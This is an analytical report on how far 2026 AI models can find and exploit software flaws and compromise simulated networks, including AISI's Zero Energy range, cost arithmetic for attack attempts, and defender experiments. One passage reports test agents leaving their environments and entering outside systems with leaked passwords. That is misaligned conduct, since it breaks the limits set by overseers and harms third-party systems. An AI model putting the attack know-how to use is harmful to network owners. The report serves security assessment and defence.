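The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 well-known organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, just after Anthropic gave its partners access to the model. But Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use, so the increase might be due as much to more searching as to a better model.

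Earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large project, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Heelan's test, o3 found the same kernel flaw much less often when he gave it more code to read.

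Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a more informative case. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and gave four false reports. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding issues than the earlier tools. However, a heavily checked project may have few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would find little.

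Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large step forward in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. Its main benefits for finding flaws were probably fewer false reports and better judgements of severity. Both come partly from better exploit writing, because a model that can demonstrate an attack has a good way to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

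### What has changed since June?

Later results make it more likely that newer models are better at finding flaws too. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. The rating matters because Mozilla develops the browser and is responsible for its code. Bot Mutiny also reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known issues to be more serious than people had thought.

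The Firefox result is the opposite of what happened with curl. Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview on Firefox and considered the model as good as elite security researchers. A new model still found another 81 serious flaws within months, which suggests that earlier models had missed many flaws that AI could find. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added after the earlier searches, but that seems unlikely to explain so many.

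A smaller discovery in Chrome also has outside confirmation. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of the browser's security barriers. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that Google fixed the problem and assigned it a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly recorded vulnerability.

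These results don't settle the question Epoch AI raised, because none of them measures discovery alone with a fixed budget. The kernel study counts exploits, so a model that found the same flaws but exploited more of them would also have done better. FrontierCyber also combines discovery and exploitation. The open-ended test on which GPT-5.6-Cyber fell behind GPT-5.6 Sol also gives points for a demonstration and for the quality of the report.

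A fair test would give several generations of models the same large project and the same budget, and count the confirmed flaws each one found. It would need software whose flaws are not yet public, and a way to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Both are hard to get, which may be why the best models had nearly solved every flaw-discovery benchmark Epoch AI could find.

### A cheaper way to search

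*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model can take several days and hundreds of millions of tokens to scan an entire project. Its system uses the model mainly to write search rules, called detectors. Agents study past vulnerabilities, write a detector for each type, and improve it by examining what it missed and what it wrongly flagged. An ordinary program can then run the detectors on any project without a language model.

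The detectors are designed to flag too much, so agents have to test the results. They first try to trigger the suspected flaw in isolation. If that works, they build a realistic copy of the target system and try to do something an attacker would want to do, such as read a private file or get past a login. A program checks whether the attack succeeded. This extends automatic checking to flaws that don't cause a crash, which sanitizers can't detect.

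Antiproof detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities from two collections, a detection rate more than 60 percentage points higher than the other methods achieved. Shakevsky and colleagues then scanned 50 widely used systems and obtained 510 proofs of exploitability. They selected 100 of these for manual review because they didn't have time to check them all. When the paper appeared in July 2026, 12 vulnerabilities had CVE numbers. Some of them could let attackers take over systems that train and run AI models.

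Twelve of the 510 proofs had received an identifier. The others may still be correct, since most had not yet had a human review and assigning an identifier takes time. But even a correct proof may not matter in practice. Language models also used each system's documentation to work out how people normally set it up and which inputs an attacker could control. If they got this wrong, an attack could work in the test and still be no threat to a real user.

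Antiproof shows that better results don't always require a longer attempt or a newly trained model. Its advantage comes from doing computation-heavy reasoning only once per type of flaw, then scanning with much less computation. But like the Linux study, it produced findings faster than people could review them.

### The work left for maintainers

For years, maintainers complained mostly about AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Many of the reports are now real, which is better for security but creates more work. According to daily.dev, the Linux kernel's security list went from 2–3 reports per week to 5–10 per day, more than an elevenfold increase, and maintainers confirm that legitimate reports have been replacing invalid ones.

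Even a simple system can add to this load. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a short script that prompted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for vulnerabilities in each of the kernel's source files. Developers have confirmed and patched five of the flaws he found, one of which was 23 years old. Claude Opus 4.6 found significantly more bugs than models released months earlier.

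At 5–10 reports a day, OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws would make up three to six months of reports. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch them. The proposed patches should help, since a maintainer can review a patch faster than they can write one. But a patch can stop a particular exploit without fixing the underlying mistake, or break something else, so somebody who knows the code still has to review each patch.

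False reports still take up maintainers' time even when they are uncommon. Mythos Preview produced only five reports for curl, which is easy to deal with. At the same error rate, a hundred reports would leave maintainers with 80 to investigate and reject.

Some of the checking can happen before a report reaches a maintainer. OpenAI describes a system that the security company Trail of Bits built with GPT-5.5-Cyber to search for variations of known flaws. The system removes duplicates, has other agents filter out likely mistakes, and sends the strongest findings to security engineers for confirmation. This moves the work from open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, to people who are paid for it.

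A larger inference budget can make the imbalance worse. Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of places they can search, but it doesn't add people who understand the kernel's memory management. Until agents can review and test repairs as reliably as they write exploits, counting discovered flaws may overstate how much extra computation helps defenders.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm can be harder to repair than a flaw in a program, because every system that uses the algorithm may have to switch to another one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*.

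The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public. They haven't named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to complete their move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

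The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit's account of a Financial Times article, the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard that protects many online financial transactions. Those details rule out the most alarming interpretation, but the discovery could still be anything from a small reduction in the work needed for an attack to a practical break of a less common algorithm.

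The announcement is strong evidence that the most capable models can find weaknesses human experts had missed, since two companies independently got this result. The companies have kept their methods secret, so we can't tell whether longer runs, new training or expert guidance was responsible.

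## Do the gains carry over to whole networks?

An exploit for one program usually gives an attacker control of one machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker must then move from that machine to the important ones. On simulated networks, the best models of late 2026 can do this reliably for a few hundred dollars, at least when nobody is defending the network. There is much less evidence from networks with active defenders or real users.

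### What a network attack demands

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker scans the target, gets in, secures a foothold, steals passwords or other credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines, and reaches the objective, typically control of the whole network.

An agent starts without a map of the network, so it has to explore, and most of what it finds is no use. It also has to remember what it found, even after compaction, because a password from the first hour may open a machine it reaches in the tenth. If it crashes a service or locks an account by mistake, it may not be able to try the same step again, whereas a failed exploit on a downloaded program only wastes tokens.

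The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-5.5 completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. But according to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, it failed every attempt at Cooling Tower, a 7-step AISI range that simulates an industrial control system. The blog attributes this to the model's unfamiliarity with industrial protocols. If so, more tokens would help only if the agent could work out the protocols during the attack.

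### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI reported that two models had solved the hardest range it had ever built, the first time it tested them. In April, SpecterOps (2026), a security company that helps AISI build its ranges, had advertised its networks as places where "AI limitations become measurable".

The range, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its security design. AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy because it wanted to test whether models could discover one themselves (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

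*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The agent starts on a Linux machine with network access but no login. It is told only to gain control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password.

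| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The comparison does not show how long a human attacker would need.

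If the true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in twelve runs would be less than 5%. So GPT-6.2 Astra is dependable on this network. But all 23 successes come from this one network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks than successes on 23 different networks would be.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve runs, with a median use of 73.1 million tokens. At the same average price, about $2.30 per million tokens, the $50 run would have used about 22 million. At least six of the runs must have used 73.1 million or more, so they would have failed under AISI's usual CTF limit of 50 million.

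AISI was particularly struck that the models got in by treating the hardened services as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

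### How much easier was it than a real attack?

The most important flaw in the test was a misconfigured router, which let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but better evidence about the rest of the attack. That part matters because attackers can get a foothold in other ways, such as with a stolen password. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

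AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets on a compromised machine, because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have made it easier to move between machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, though many real companies are further behind.

The network was small and had no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old machines. This gave the agents less to search but also fewer weaknesses to find, so it could have helped or hurt them. According to Zorz, AISI acknowledges that a network without cloud services is unusual today.

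AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what OpenAI's customers can get them to do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk scale. One criterion for that tier is the ability to plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

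The range had automatic protection on individual machines, which the agents got past, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, reset passwords or disconnected compromised machines. The test therefore can't show whether defenders would have noticed the agents.

### Could more computation have rescued the weaker model?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve Zero Energy, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even twelve failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 22%. If the true rate were 5%, an attacker would need about 45 fresh attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At $168 each, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, those attempts would cost about $7,600, which a serious criminal group could afford.

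However, Sol's true rate may be close to zero, because it seems to have lacked a skill the attack needed. Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, so it can keep a long attack going when there is a route to follow, but Zero Energy required it to find a route that nobody had planted. Irregular's challenges on real systems also have no planted flaws, and Sol solved far fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra did. A longer run gives a model more time for research but doesn't improve its ideas.

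The best counterexample comes from Booz Allen, a US defence contractor. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the company tested the models on a live network, only Claude Mythos finished the attack. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap. So a test can show a sharp split between models that mostly disappears with a better scaffold. Booz Allen concludes that evaluating a model in isolation understates the risk, and that evaluations should measure the model together with its scaffold, its tools and its freedom to act. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it argues in its report for faster investment in AI attack and defence, but the conclusion fits the earlier evidence that scaffolds change security scores a lot.

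It is hard to say whether a better scaffold would have helped Sol as much on Zero Energy, because that depends on whether Sol kept losing track of its progress or lacked a skill. Knowing where its runs stopped would help distinguish the two. If Sol was still reaching new machines when time ran out, a larger budget might have been enough, but if every run got stuck at the same service, Sol probably needed a new idea or a hint.

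The split is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Any of these could have made the difference, and the two models may also differ in size. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra did, but that gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, unless OpenAI says what it changed.

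Training directly on networks like this one would be difficult. A group of eight attempts, as in the earlier GRPO examples, would take about 123 hours of agent time and cost over $1,300 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost per attempt. A developer would pay less than the public price and could run the attempts in parallel, but training needs many such groups. A pass-or-fail reward would also have provided no training signal for either model, because all of Sol's attempts failed and all of GPT-6.2 Astra's succeeded. Developers may therefore find it more practical to train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over.

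### Active defenders

Defenders change the value of extra computation, because a longer attack gives them more time to notice it. Suppose, with an invented number, that a security team has a 10% chance in each hour of detecting and removing the attacker. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes undetected is

0.9ᵗ

This is about 57% for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 20% for its median run, and 1% for GPT-6 Astra's median run. The two models have nearly identical success rates on an undefended network, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be far more dangerous on this defended network because it is faster. Real detection depends on what an agent does as well as how long it takes, so a slow, quiet attack might do better than a fast, noisy one. But an attacker can't assume that ten times the tokens will help, or that the target will be unchanged after a failed attempt.

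Some experiments have added a defender. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an automated one that closes network ports and changes access rules during an attack. The company says that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, and that the defender prevented every attack in several military-style configurations. This is encouraging, but the range is so wide that the outcome must depend heavily on the network or set-up. Alias Robotics also develops such systems, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the best results.

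A defender in a simulation can close a port without cutting off a real customer or hospital ward. A company has to weigh each block against the work it interrupts, because a defender that blocked everything would stop every attack but also lock out every user. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A realistic test would therefore need to measure how much legitimate work the defender disrupts as well as how many attacks it stops.

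This is also a problem for training defenders with reinforcement learning. A reward for stopping attacks is easy to compute on a range, but if it leaves out disruption, it would reinforce shutting the network down. The earlier finding that defensive agents learn best from rewards tied to the goal applies only if the goal includes keeping the network usable.

### Live networks

The clearest comparison with professionals comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which tested ten professionals, six existing agents and a new scaffold called ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS writes prompts as it goes, starts as many sub-agents as it needs, and checks suspected vulnerabilities before reporting them.

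ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found 9 valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid, which suggests that it made 11 submissions and 2 were invalid. Existing scaffolds such as Codex and CyAgent did worse than most of the professionals. The scaffold evidently mattered a lot, although some of ARTEMIS's lead may have come from the extra computation its sub-agents used. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

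With so few findings, one or two more could have changed the ranking. The test also rewarded finding weaknesses across a network, which suits agents that can search many machines at once. It didn't require anyone to take over the whole network, so it complements Zero Energy more than it confirms it. The agents gave more false reports than people did and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. These results date from December 2025, and the newest models are much better at using computers, so they probably struggle less with graphical interfaces.

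Some tests have also involved live systems by accident. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models left their test environments and entered outside systems, mostly with simple methods such as trying leaked passwords.

Criminals' use of agents is another kind of evidence. In September, Britain had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. By late November, the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking scaffolds with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

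The NCSC says that these attackers exploit only known weaknesses, and that the agents' tools provide no capability a typical attacker would lack. The agents make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Improving known attacks in this way is quite different from the original research AISI saw on Zero Energy, and it requires neither the strongest model nor a new training method. Because the attacker doesn't need any particular target, a cheap model that tries known weaknesses against thousands of organisations can succeed often even if it fails against almost all of them.

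The Zero Energy result is more worrying for organisations that have already fixed the well-known weaknesses. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in the strongest models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A well-protected network used to be a poor target because finding a new way in took scarce experts a long time. If a model can do the same work for $168, more of these networks become worth attacking. The attacker would still need access to such a model without its safeguards and a way to evade the people monitoring the network.
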